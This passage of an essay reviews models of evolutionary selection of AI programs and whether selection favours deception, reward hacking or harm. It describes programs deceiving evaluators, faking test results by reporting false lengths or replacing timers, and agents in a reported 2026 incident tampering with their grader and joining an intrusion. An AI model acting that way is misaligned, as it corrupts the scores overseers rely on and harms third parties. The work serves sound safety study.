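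The general proof uses the same idea. An unlocked program loses at least a fraction η of its offspring to the locked group, so the unlocked group can grow by at most 1 − η times the maximum fitness. Locked copies of a program with close to the maximum fitness multiply faster than that, so locked programs eventually make up almost the whole population. Exact copying also took over in some of Hintze's populations. It arose there by mutation, whereas Harris assumes that every program can do it.

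Under a weaker condition, each program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least η times the maximum, but fitness can keep fluctuating.

These results depend on a simplified model. It tracks expected shares of the population, so a good design can't disappear through bad luck. Its programs can't communicate, merge their code, or respond to their rivals or to people's behavior. Many real loops don't fit these assumptions. For example, GEPA can combine two candidates, and ShinkaEvolve passes advice between lineages. Harris therefore calls the conclusions provisional.

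### How maximal fitness can coexist with unlimited harm

A program has high fitness if people give its descendants a lot of computing, whether or not the program is good for those people. Harris therefore adds a separate quantity, utility, which can vary among programs with the same fitness. If the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes without sudden jumps, the population's expected utility approaches the average for programs of maximum fitness.

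That average may still be low. In the four-prompt example, selection that reached maximum fitness would have settled on the worst prompt.

The guarantee fails if harm has no limit. Under convergence, programs with low fitness become a vanishing share of the population, but some can still run. Harris gives an example in which a program's utility is the logarithm of its fitness. A program with zero fitness then has a utility of minus infinity, so even a tiny share of such programs makes the average utility minus infinity.

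The same problem arises even if harm is finite. Suppose the share of dangerous programs halves every generation while the damage each one can do triples. Expected damage then grows by 50% every generation, even as mean fitness approaches its maximum.

Selection also acts too late to prevent this kind of harm. People can prevent a disastrous program from having descendants, but they usually find out that it is disastrous by running it. Animal breeders can tolerate a failure that affects a single animal, but people selecting programs can't rely on selection alone if the first failure might be irreversible. Müller and colleagues' point about rare failures therefore matters even when people fully control copying.

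### When both capability and deception pay

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the evaluator. Each program has a capability design and a deception strategy, which its successors change independently. Under the locking condition, both parts approach their maximum.

Suppose capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3. Only a program with the maximum of both can reach the highest possible fitness, 13. An honest program with full capability has a fitness of 10, so the ratio of the best deceptive programs to these honest ones grows by 30% every generation. If deception added at most 0.1, the ratio would grow by 1% per generation and still double about every 70 generations.

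Much of this conclusion follows from the assumption that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught most deception and punished it, honest programs would get the highest fitness from the second part, and the same theorem would predict honesty. Boudry expects roughly this from companies that retrain their models. The theorem doesn't settle who is right about detection, but it does show that greater capability won't eliminate deception if the two are rewarded separately.

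Programs might also have to choose between capability and deception. Suppose an agent has ten hours, and each hour of real work adds one unit of fitness. The fittest agent spends all ten hours working if an hour of persuasion adds half a unit, and all ten persuading if it adds two units. Harris assumes that capability and deception are independent, so a program in the model never has to give up capability to deceive.

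### Objective tests

Harris suggests that people could reduce the danger by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. The paper acknowledges that this would not eliminate reward hacking, but it could remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators.

The suggestion is correct that flattering people doesn't raise a score that no person's opinion affects. But evolved programs have exploited objective tests too, for example by reporting a false length or replacing the timer. Anyone who trusted those scores would have been misled, even though the programs had exploited only the scoring software.

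Automatic selection can also favor behavior that looks deceptive, as it did with Ofria's test and the language-model judges. Replacing people with software therefore matters less than preventing candidates from affecting their own scores in unintended ways. To prevent this, the evaluator has to measure the result directly instead of accepting a value, log or claim from the candidate.

One advantage of objective tests is that people can often fix them, as researchers did with the KV-cache evaluator, whereas a person's tendency to believe a confident explanation is much harder to fix.

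A narrow objective test can also select against good conduct. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model agents that can either complete a task or follow a rule, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. In a test environment that rewards only the task, the lineage that always pursues the task grows fastest. That lineage dies out the first time the wider environment rewards following the rule.

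If the environment rewards pursuing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, the fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule. An average copy succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always pursues the task, but the lineage survives in both kinds of generation. This supports part of the domestication argument, since people who reward good conduct can get more of it. It also means a benchmark that doesn't reward restraint is a poor replacement for human judgment.

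Brennan and colleagues describe a related incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks, and about 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation found that the agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, though it also found cases of restraint. The incident shows that agents may try to influence a score even when the task is well defined, but it isn't evidence of evolution, because the investigation doesn't establish how the agents acquired these tendencies.

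### Whether harm requires selfishness

Hendrycks and Boudry both focus on whether selection will produce selfish AI. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject that focus in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*.

The experiments with evolving agents give some support to this view. None of the silent calculators that Pilgrim and colleagues bred was pursuing its own interest, but a company relying on their answers could still suffer serious losses. The mutant that wiped out one of Hintze's populations also ended its own lineage.

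The submissive AI that the domestication argument predicts can also do harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* finds no reason to fear that AI will want to dominate people, but it warns that chatbots can reinforce their users' unrealistic beliefs. It cites cases in which people developed psychosis or killed themselves after such encouragement. Selection for agreeableness would favor the behavior that caused this harm.

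Partial alignment also does not ensure a good outcome. In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, selection may preserve some activities that benefit people, but too few to prevent human decline as AI becomes more abundant. So even if Boudry and Friederich are right that breeding tends to produce obedient systems, those systems could still be dangerous.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "selfish." Under Hendrycks's definition, an agent that cheats customers and is copied more as a result can be selfish without having any desires. Boudry sees the same agent as a tool that people breed for profit, and thinks that calling it selfish hides who is responsible.

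Both descriptions fit Hendrycks's agent that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught. Its owner controls all the copying and gets the behavior it paid for, while the agent harms people who have no say in which agents are copied. The agent also meets the definition of self-favoring behavior used here, because it gains copies through behavior that harms others. Selection can therefore favor selfish behavior even when humans fully control it, as long as the people who do the selecting profit from that behavior.
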